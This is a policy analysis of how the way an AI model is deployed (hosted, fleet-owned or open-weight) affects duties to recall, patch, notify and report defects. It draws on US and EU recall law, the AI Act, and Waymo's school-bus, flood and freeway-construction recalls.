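# How hosted and released deployment change the duties to recall, patch, notify and report for AI

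## Three ways to deploy an AI model and four duties after deployment

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. A model can turn out to have a defect after people have begun to use it. It may give dangerous advice, drive past a stopped school bus or help with a crime when it should refuse. Makers of cars and household appliances have long had duties to fix or take back defective products, warn the people who have them and tell the authorities. A model's provider, the organisation that develops it, can do more or less of this depending on how it deployed the model. It may run the model only on its own servers, build it into machines it owns (such as driverless taxis) or publish the weights as a file that anyone can copy.

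Capable published models are now in wide commercial use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, found that Chinese ones are used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Models that stay on a provider's servers now act as agents. InfoQ (2026) reported that the Claude service Anthropic runs for customers of Amazon's cloud includes managed agents, code execution and web search. A defect in such a service can therefore lead to an action on someone's real systems as well as a bad answer.

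### How a model reaches its users

The NTIA, a US government agency that has studied published weights, describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training on many examples sets their values. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Hardware is an obstacle for the largest models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, at eight specialised Nvidia processors, which cost at least $256,000 without the servers to hold them. A much smaller model that DeepSeek made from one of its large ones runs on a personal computer.

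In a hosted deployment, the model file stays on servers that the provider controls. A user types into an app, or a customer's program sends a request through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model runs on the server, which sends back only the reply. The provider can therefore monitor requests, limit how many a customer sends and block a user at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. They also note that the model behind the interface can change without notice, which is a drawback for customers.

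A fleet-owned model runs outside the provider's servers, but only in machines that its maker owns and operates. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, is the main example. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains driving models that are too big to run in a car, then uses distillation to transfer what they have learned to smaller models that can. In the car, the smaller model proposes paths and a separate layer of software checks them. Passengers never handle the model. To improve the software, Waymo uses another model to search driving logs for poor driving, turns those events into training data, tests the corrected software in simulation and sends it to the cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Waymo therefore owns and operates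 thousands of copies of the model on public streets.

In an open-weight release, the provider publishes the model's weights, often on a platform such as Hugging Face. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and freely modify. It avoids "open source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code.

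Once someone has downloaded a model, they can use it without the provider's involvement. They can run it on a computer at home or on a rented one, and feed it data that the provider never sees. They can also change it by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), storing the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization), removing some of the weights (pruning) or merging the model with another. Each of these produces a derivative, which they can also publish. Hugging Face can take a model down, but people who already have the file can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI first released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent instead of a hosting platform. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system that, as the NTIA notes, no single party controls.

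The person at the end of this chain may not know which model they are using. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what Airbnb told House investigators. The company runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A guest who writes to the assistant is therefore using a model that Alibaba trained and that Airbnb has altered and now operates. In AI policy, Airbnb is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. The same is true of the delivery company DoorDash, which has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese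 open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the models appeal to companies because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the job.

### Mixed cases

Many arrangements fall between these three, such as a closed model that another company resells. Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation compares two ways a business can buy Claude through AWS. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service and sets the usage limits. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the service and sets the limits, AWS alone processes the customer's data, and new features arrive on AWS's schedule. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* also says that Anthropic operates the first service and AWS operates the second.

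The distinction affects who can see users' prompts and the model's replies. For the Claude Fable models on Bedrock, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps them for up to 30 days, that its staff may review them and that it does not pass them to the model's provider, Anthropic. AWS does this because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, so Anthropic influences monitoring that it does not carry out. AWS keeps no prompts or replies for Claude Opus 4.8. The reseller also handles contact with customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS writes to the customer's account address about a suspected violation and can suspend the customer's access.

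Another mixed case is a model that sits on customers' own devices but accepts remote updates. Google's Chrome browser can install a small model, Gemini Nano, on a user's computer, where websites can use it to summarise or proofread text. The user holds the copy, but Chrome manages it. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome checks for a new version when it starts, downloads it in full in the background while the old one keeps working, and then switches over without a pause. Chrome can also delete the model, even mid-session, for instance when disk space runs low or a company's administrator has disabled the feature. These changes do not reach a computer that stays switched off or offline.

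Some providers publish a model's weights and also serve the model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues list DeepSeek v3 as available through the developer's own API and through those of other companies. DeepSeek can change the copy on its own servers at any time, but this doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model is another operator between the developer and the user, and it may or may not use the powers it has. For example, Bedrock stores suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

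### Recall, patch, notify, report

A recall remedies, disables or takes back products already in users' hands, though statutes differ in what their definitions cover. The provider owes a recall to the people who hold the product and to anyone else it could hurt, which for a robotaxi means everyone else on the road. A withdrawal, such as taking a model's page off Hugging Face, is a weaker measure that stops further supply but leaves existing copies where they are.

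A patch is a change to the model, or to the software around it, that corrects a defect. The provider owes it to users and to deployers, whose own products have the same defect until they receive the patch. The surrounding software counts because much of a hosted model's safety depends on filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and a provider can sometimes correct a defect by adjusting a filter without changing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial for the user to disable on a downloaded model.

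Notification means telling users, deployers or others at risk about a defect and what to do about it. The provider owes the information, and the recipients have to act on it. Incident reporting means telling a public authority about a harmful or dangerous event that has happened. The authority can then investigate, compare the event with others and decide whether to order any action.

These duties often arise together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 3,067 copies of the company's driving software. In certain circumstances, cars running the software stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus was still showing its red lights or stop arm. Waymo declared a recall, and every affected car had already received the remedy, a patch. The company sent no notices to owners because it owned all the cars.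 The filing also informed the regulator, though it reported a defect rather than a single event.

### What a remedy depends on

To carry out these duties, a provider needs some combination of four abilities: locating the copies in use, observing how they behave, changing them, and contacting the people who run them or build on them. A patch mainly requires the ability to change copies, and a notice mainly requires a way to contact people. An incident report requires that somebody observed the incident. A recall usually requires several of these abilities at once.

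Locating a hosted model is simple because the provider knows its own servers. Locating the copies in a fleet is nearly as simple. Waymo identified the cars its recall covered from its own information about the software on each one. Locating copies of published weights is hard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, but a download count does not show where the copies went or how many further copies were made. A holder can rename a model and pass it on inside another product. Researchers are developing ways to trace a modified model to its original, using hidden marks in the weights or comparisons between models. Casper and colleagues report that current marks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning and quantization, and that mapping which models on a platform like Hugging Face derive from which others would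 take millions of pairwise comparisons.

How much a developer can observe also depends on how the model is deployed. Requests to a hosted model pass through the provider's servers, and a robotaxi's logs go back to its maker. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers have no central point from which to monitor the use of downloaded weights. It suggests indirect signals: patterns of abuse on the developer's comparable hosted models, checks on publicly posted derivatives, and warning systems shared among developers. Developers can learn about kinds of misuse from these signals, but not what a particular copy is doing. Hosts do not always monitor use either. Some customers require, for confidentiality, that the host store none of their prompts, and AWS offers that setting for many models.

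The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Some users chose the downloaded version because they can keep it unchanged, and Solaiman and colleagues count guaranteed access to the same version among the benefits of running a model locally. A deployer may also have altered the model so much by the time a fix appears that the fix no longer fits. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how providers disclose changes to their models, also allows for this complication.

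A provider's ability to contact users depends on accounts and contracts. A hosted provider has an address for each customer, but when the customer is a deployer, the provider may not know who uses the deployer's app. A publisher of weights has no customer list unless it required people to register before downloading, and even that list would omit anyone who got a copy from someone else. Alibaba, for example, has no sales record that would identify Airbnb as a user of its models.

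The table shows what the provider can do under each arrangement, whether or not it does so.

| Deployment | Locate copies | Observe behaviour | Change copies | Contact people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Yes | Yes, unless it agrees to keep no data | Yes | Yes, its direct customers |
| Fleet-owned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed: the maker runs every copy |
| Open-weight | No | Only indirect signals | No | Only by public announcement |
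| Closed, resold through another company's cloud | Yes, in the cloud | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company | Through the cloud company |
| On customers' devices, with remote updates | Partly, when a device connects | Little | Yes, when a device connects | Partly, through the software |
| Open-weight, also served by the provider | On its own servers only | On its own servers only | On its own servers only | Its API customers only |

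The entries in the row for customers' devices depend more than the others on how the maker designed the product. Solaiman and colleagues warn that powerful models on devices are hard to monitor. Chrome can replace Gemini Nano only because Google built an update channel into the browser. A manufacturer that shipped a model on its devices without such a channel would have little more control over the copies than a publisher of open weights, even if it had kept the weights secret.

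## What a recall is in law, and whether a model can be recalled

In law, a recall is mostly a notice plus a free remedy, and the product seldom goes back to its maker. A carmaker, for example, usually writes to the owner and offers a free repair at a dealership, and the owner decides whether to accept the offer. The duty also binds makers who sold their products years ago and cannot reach all of them. A provider's lack of control over published weights therefore does not settle whether it could owe a recall.

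### Vehicle recalls in the United States

Either the manufacturer or the head of NHTSA can determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer then has five working days to report it under Part 573, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* regulation (2015). The initial report must at least name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles and describe the defect. Other details can follow once the manufacturer has confirmed them: the number of vehicles recalled, the estimated percentage with the defect, the events that led to the decision, and the planned remedy.

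Part 577, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), requires the manufacturer to write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of its report. It must use state records to find the registered owner or, failing that, write to the last purchaser it knows of. The letter must explain the defect, what may set it off, how dangerous it is, what precautions to take and how to get the free remedy. It may not suggest that there is no defect. If the remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer must write anyway, then write again when it is. A leasing company that receives such a letter has ten days to send a copy to the person driving the car. A manufacturer can contest an agency decision in court, but NHTSA can order it to send owners a provisional notice while the case runs. If too few vehicles come in, the agency can also order a follow-up letter. NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall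 Notification* (2025) proposed requiring electronic notice as well as paper mail.

The remedy is a repair, a replacement or a refund of the purchase price less depreciation. Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, the manufacturer must provide it free "when the vehicle or equipment is presented for remedy". The duty to repair therefore applies only once the owner brings the car in, which private owners have no legal obligation to do. However, *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adds that federal law bans selling a new car, or renting out any car, with an open recall. It also found that software updates can remedy some recalls without a trip to a dealership, and NHTSA officials said such recalls are becoming more common.

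Part 573 applies to vehicles "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". A carmaker that finds a fault in cars still at the factory can fix them without a recall. By that test, a hosted model remains under the provider's direct control, while published weights leave it on release. Because the duty depends on the loss of direct control, the wording weakens the argument that a provider cannot owe a recall for copies it no longer controls. In practice the line is less clear, since Waymo files recalls for cars that it owns and operates.

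The regulation also covers a situation similar to the use of one company's model in another company's product. When several manufacturers' vehicles contain a supplier's defective part, the supplier must report the part, and each manufacturer must report its own vehicles. The supplier must also list the name, address and telephone number of every manufacturer that bought the part, and a company that publishes weights could not draw up such a list.

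### Consumer products and medical devices

For toys, appliances and thousands of other goods, the American regulator is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Processes for Addressing Product Defect Cases* (2020) describes how its system works. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must all notify the CPSC immediately, which its rules define as within 24 hours, when they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product:

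- fails to comply with a safety rule or standard that the CPSC enforces or relies on;
- has a defect that could create a substantial hazard; or
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The duty to report can start earlier for a toymaker than for a carmaker. A carmaker has five days to report after it decides that a defect is a safety defect, whereas a toymaker has to report once it has evidence suggesting one. The difference would matter for AI, because a defect may first appear as scattered, odd complaints that a provider could study for months before deciding whether they reveal a safety defect.

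After the report, CPSC staff assess the hazard and negotiate a corrective action plan with the company. Most recalls are voluntary, partly because the agency must gather evidence to prove the hazard if it wants to compel one. It coordinated 259 voluntary recalls in the 2019 fiscal year, covering about 20 million units. When it announced a workshop on recalls, the CPSC described a recall as generally a public notice together with a repair, replacement or refund.

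The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes between fixing a product where it is and taking it away. Under Part 806 of its regulations, a *correction* is the repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling, destruction or inspection of a device without moving it from where people use it. A *removal* takes the device somewhere else for one of those purposes. The company must report either one within ten working days of starting it if the aim is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may present one. The FDA's definition of a recall covers both, if the product breaks the law and the agency would otherwise take legal action. A hospital that installs new software on an infusion pump at the bedside is therefore making a correction, which can also be a recall. A patch to an AI model is a correction in this sense too, because nothing has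 to be sent back.

### Product safety law in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers the general safety of consumer products, defines a recall more literally, as any measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have. It defines a withdrawal as any measure to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. A company that recalls a product must normally offer the consumer a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. Consumers can do the repair themselves if it is easy and safe, but the company must then supply the instructions and free parts or software updates. A consumer may therefore keep a recalled product, even though the definition refers to its return.

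The duty arises when a manufacturer has reason to believe, from information it already has, that its product is dangerous. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the company must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the product, tell consumers and inform the national authorities. If it cannot contact every buyer, the regulation requires it to publicise the recall as widely as possible through its website, social media, newsletters and shops, and through the mass media where appropriate. A publisher of model weights could take most of these steps.

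It is less clear whether the regulation covers such a publisher. The definition of a product covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use, including one supplied free. The list of safety factors includes a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", so the regulation clearly covers a talking toy with a model inside. A file of weights on its own is a harder case, because the definition does not mention software. Robotaxis fall outside the regulation because it excludes equipment on which consumers ride when a transport company operates it.

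### How many products a recall reaches

NHTSA measures a recall by its completion rate. NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021) gives the formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Vehicles that a mechanic inspected and found sound count as remedied. If a company recalls 100,000 cars, owners have scrapped or exported 5,000 of them, and the company repairs 57,000, the completion rate is 57,000 ÷ 95,000, or 60 percent. The major manufacturers' actual rate was also 60 percent for vehicles recalled from 2014 to 2018, as of the fifth quarter after a remedy became available, with large recalls weighted more heavily than small ones. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives newer rates and breaks them down by the age of the vehicle and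 the speed of the remedy.

| Vehicles recalled | Share remedied by the fifth quarter |
|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 60% |
| 2010–2022 | 61% |
| 2015, the lowest year of 2010–2022 | 52% |
| 2022, the highest year of 2010–2022 | 69% |
| 2018–2022, where the oldest vehicle was at most three years old | 84% |
| 2010–2022, where owners heard of a remedy within 60 days | about 80% |
| 2010–2022, where the remedy took a year | about 50% |

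About four in ten recalled vehicles had no recorded repair more than a year after a fix became available. NHTSA cannot verify the numbers that manufacturers send it. It also has no data on how owners judge the risk of a given defect, which it believes plays a significant part in whether they get the repair. Among the factors it could measure, the vehicle's age matters most. New cars go back to dealers for warranty work, and the dealers know who bought them. Older cars change hands, and dealers lose track of them. Developers lose track of copies of a model's weights in a similar way, but faster.

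Persistent outreach can raise recall completion rates. Defective Takata air bags caused 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States, according to GAO, and NHTSA required the carmakers to do much more than send owners a letter. They contacted owners at least monthly by post, email, telephone and social media, offered loan cars and mobile repairs, and worked with state vehicle registries, insurers and independent garages. Completion rose to almost 80 percent. These methods depend on records of who owns each car, and no such register exists for downloaded models.

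For consumer products, CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65 percent across 865 closed cases from the 2014 to 2016 fiscal years. That rate includes stock still with manufacturers, distributors and retailers, which is much easier to correct than products already in people's homes. In a separate study of 32 recalls, the CPSC found that only about 25 percent of the consumers believed to be using a recalled product contacted the company about it.

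The correction rate can also understate a recall's effect, because some people throw the product away without claiming the remedy. GAO gives the example of a parent who hears that a toy from a fast food meal has been recalled and throws it away. This removes the hazard, but the CPSC's statistics do not count the toy as corrected. A correction rate for downloaded models would likewise miss people who deleted their copy after reading a warning.

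Under recall law, a recall still counts as one even if it misses many of the products. A manufacturer that reaches 60 percent of its cars has carried out a recall, though NHTSA may press it to do better. The agency can judge completion because it knows roughly how many cars the recall covers. Nobody knows how many copies of a model's published weights are in use, so nobody can calculate a completion rate for them. A regulator could check whether the provider had issued a warning and offered a fix, but not what share of the copies they had reached.

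### What the AI Act means by a recall

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has its own definitions of recall and withdrawal, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A "recall of an AI system" is any measure that aims to achieve "the return to the provider", "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A "withdrawal of an AI system" is any measure "aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market.

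This definition suits software better than the one in the product safety regulation, since disabling a system counts as much as getting it back. It also depends on a measure's aim, so a recall that fails to reach every copy is still a recall. Oddly, though, it covers only systems that deployers have, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose, such as a hobbyist who runs a model at home.

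The definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal" cover only AI systems, which the Act elsewhere distinguishes from general-purpose models. Its article on scope, as held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists companies that supply AI systems separately from companies that supply general-purpose models. The definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" each mention both systems and models. The drafters evidently knew how to include models, but did not do so for "recall" or "withdrawal". The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged.

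An AI system is roughly what a person or business uses, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot. A general-purpose model is a component inside it, and many systems can share one. For example, Airbnb's customer assistant is a system that uses Alibaba's Qwen model. Taking the assistant out of service would leave every other product built on Qwen running.

### The Commission's power over models

Yet the Act does provide for the recall of a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things that the Commission, the EU's executive, may ask of a general-purpose model's provider "where necessary and appropriate":

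- take measures to comply with the provider's basic duties under the Act, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, after an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level; or
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Only the request to reduce a risk expressly requires an evaluation. On the wording alone, the Commission could ask for a recall without one if the request were necessary and appropriate, but in practice it would probably want the evidence an evaluation provides. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and to demand access through an API or to the source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

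Before requesting any measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model has systemic risk and the provider offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This resembles the CPSC's negotiated plans more than an order to pull a product from sale. Going by the text alone, I would expect most cases to end there. But although the Act speaks of "requesting" measures, Article 101 sets fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.

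The Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

Article 93 doesn't specify what recalling a model involves. The natural reading is to adapt the Act's definition for systems, so that a provider recalls a model by getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A stricter reader could object that the Act defines recall only for systems, and that a provider should not face a large fine over an undefined term. This objection has some force when the provider cannot tell which steps would satisfy the request, but much less when it can simply turn the model off.

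### Three test cases

Suppose a hosted model gives dangerous medical advice and its provider switches it off. This fits the AI Act's idea of a recall because it disables the model's use for every business customer, even though nothing is returned, as the model never left the provider's servers. It is also a withdrawal, because it stops new supply. If another company's cloud serves the model, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock, the provider needs that company to act too.

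Switching a model off removes the hazard but leaves the customer without a substitute. When a car is recalled in the United States, the owner gets a repair, a replacement or money, whereas the AI Act's definition of a recall does not require the provider to offer the user a substitute. The provider might therefore prefer to replace the model with a corrected one. Under the FDA's rules, that would be a correction. The AI Act seems to distinguish it from a recall, because Article 20, which covers high-risk systems, lists bringing a system into conformity as a separate corrective action from withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. Replacing the model could still be considered a recall because it takes the old version out of service, but only if each version counts as a separate system or model. The definition of a recall does not settle whether it does.

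The same overnight update to a robotaxi company's whole fleet may count as a recall under one law and not under another. In the United States, the update can be the remedy in a formal recall, as it was in Waymo's school bus recall. The EU's general product safety regulation excludes the vehicles, and passengers would have nothing to return even if it applied. The AI Act's definition of a recall also fits poorly, because it concerns systems that deployers already have, and a company that builds a system for its own cars has supplied it to nobody else. EU vehicle safety law, which is separate from the AI Act, sets most of the rules for cars.

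Deleting published weights from the provider's page is a withdrawal in the ordinary sense of both EU definitions, though only a partial one if other sites still offer the file. It is not a recall, because it doesn't return or disable existing copies. For example, if Alibaba took down every Qwen page, Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant would keep answering guests.

A provider could recall published weights, in the usual legal sense of "recall", by announcing the defect, asking holders to stop using the model and delete it, and publishing a corrected version free of charge. Those steps aim to take the old copies out of service, and the AI Act's definition of a recall for AI systems requires only a measure with that aim. They also come close to what Part 577 requires of a carmaker, which is a description of the defect, a warning and a free remedy that the owner may ignore. Published weights cannot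 be recalled in the sense of getting every copy back, but carmakers do not get every car back either.

The comparison with cars has limits. A car owner normally gains from having the brakes fixed, while someone who uses a model to write malware may value the defect that the provider wants to remove. Model weights, unlike cars, can also be copied, so one person who keeps the defective weights can supply any number of others after the provider has withdrawn them. If the Commission requested a recall under Article 93, a publisher of weights could prove that it had warned the public and offered a replacement, but not that the old model was out of use.

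## Robotaxi recalls when the maker owns every vehicle

Waymo makes the driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service, so its recalls don't depend on owners responding to a letter. It decides where the cars drive and can keep them off the kinds of road they handle badly. Its recalls show how the duties to recall, patch, notify and report change when one company controls every copy of the software.

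### Three recalls

Waymo recalls the driving software, which its reports list as equipment. In the school bus recall, according to NHTSA's copy of the report, the affected versions begin with a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had earlier designed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. Combined with the new predictions, that design meant that once a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The design had not caused this problem before the release.

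Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, the same day one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta case led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had only that one report, but it judged that earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

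Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

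The flood recall moved faster, but without a software fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit (in San Antonio, according to TTNews). The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, it decided to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles.

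Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report, which defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". The interim remedy changed where and when the cars could drive, so a car could receive it without getting any better at handling water. NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo must file an amended report describing the final remedy.

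The third recall concerned freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

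Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, before all the cars had the update.

| | School buses (25E084) | Flooded roads (26E026) | Freeway construction zones (26E035) |
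|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First event in Waymo's account | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Limits on where cars drive | None | 20 April 2026 | 19 May 2026, after an earlier limit had ended |
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| New software in every car | 17 November 2025 | Still in development when Waymo filed | 29 June 2026 |

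Waymo can impose restrictions like those of 20 April and 19 May within a day, before its engineers know exactly what went wrong. A conventional carmaker can only advise owners not to drive a car until a dealer has repaired it, and some will drive it anyway. Like Waymo, a company running a hosted model can turn off one feature and leave the rest working.

### No owners to notify

In the flood and freeway reports, as in the school bus one, Waymo says it owes no owner notices under Part 577 because it owns every affected vehicle. This is a sensible reading of a rule about letters to owners, since Waymo would be writing to itself. NHTSA does not object in its replies, although they still contain standard wording meant for ordinary recalls. In the flood letter, NHTSA reminds Waymo to submit a draft of any owner letter before mailing it to customers. The freeway letter, NHTSA's *Software May Allow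 Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), says Waymo will update the software "free of charge", although Waymo is the only owner.

The main remaining disclosure is the Part 573 report, which NHTSA makes public. The reporting deadline runs from the decision that a safety defect exists, so Waymo can fix its cars first and still report on time. In the school bus case, it announced the recall on 5 December, and its report is dated 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car received the fix.

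Waymo filed the freeway report earlier in the process, on 12 June. It had kept its cars off freeways since 19 May but had not yet installed the new software. NHTSA also has a version dated 17 June, in which Waymo describes the remedy in one sentence and promises to update the filing once it has deployed one. The 2 July version contains the details. Regulators may have known more than the public by then. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes a company statement that Waymo "proactively notified state and federal regulators" as well as restricting freeway driving.

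There is a good argument for letting Waymo change its software before it completes a formal recall decision, since waiting would leave children near cars with the defect for longer. But that doesn't justify delaying public notice until the fix is complete. Waymo's committee approved the hotfix on 30 October, and the last car received it on 17 November. A short notice on 30 October would have warned bus drivers and parents during those 18 days without delaying the installation.

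### What happened after the fixes

Waymo's school bus recall had a completion rate of 100 percent before the company even filed. Yet the violations continued.

The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. At least five of the Austin incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had issued an update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, which relays Reuters reporting. By January 2026, the Austin district knew of 20 incidents that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped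 School Buses* (2026).

The district asked Waymo to stop driverless operation around school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company attributed the recall to its duty to recognise "when our behavior should be better".

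It was technically possible for Waymo to honour the request. Five months later, it limited its service by time and place within hours of the San Antonio flood. With a similar limit around Austin's schools, Waymo would have lost rides at busy times of day, and some families would have lost a service they may have relied on. But the limit would also have given Waymo time to find out whether the update worked.

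*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of one of the later incidents by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but can't order a recall. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

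The November update could hardly have prevented this. It stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to stay still, but here the car did stay still until a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could train its agents better, show them a clearer picture or program the car to wait whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. Each would be a fleet-wide remedy, but only the last would patch the driving software. The recall report describes one cause of passing a school bus, so Waymo's cars could still pass school buses after it removed that cause from every car.

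In November 2026 the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA closed its original investigation and on 6 November opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's completion date of 17 November 2025. It will examine what caused them and could demand a new or wider recall.

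That finding doesn't prove that the update had no effect. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and almost a year between the rollout and the query. Even if the fix had made violations much rarer, most of them could still have happened in the longer period. The number that would settle the matter is a failure rate:

failure rate = illegal passes ÷ encounters with stopped school buses

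Waymo should be able to use its logs to estimate both figures for the periods before and after the update, but outsiders can't. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked even the total number of incidents as confidential.

Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. If Waymo is right, later changes may have succeeded where the first one fell short. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and someone willing to issue it. Waymo's first known event, on 22 September 2025, produced no citation, and the company found it through its monitoring. A count of events from that monitoring would be much better evidence than a count of citations.

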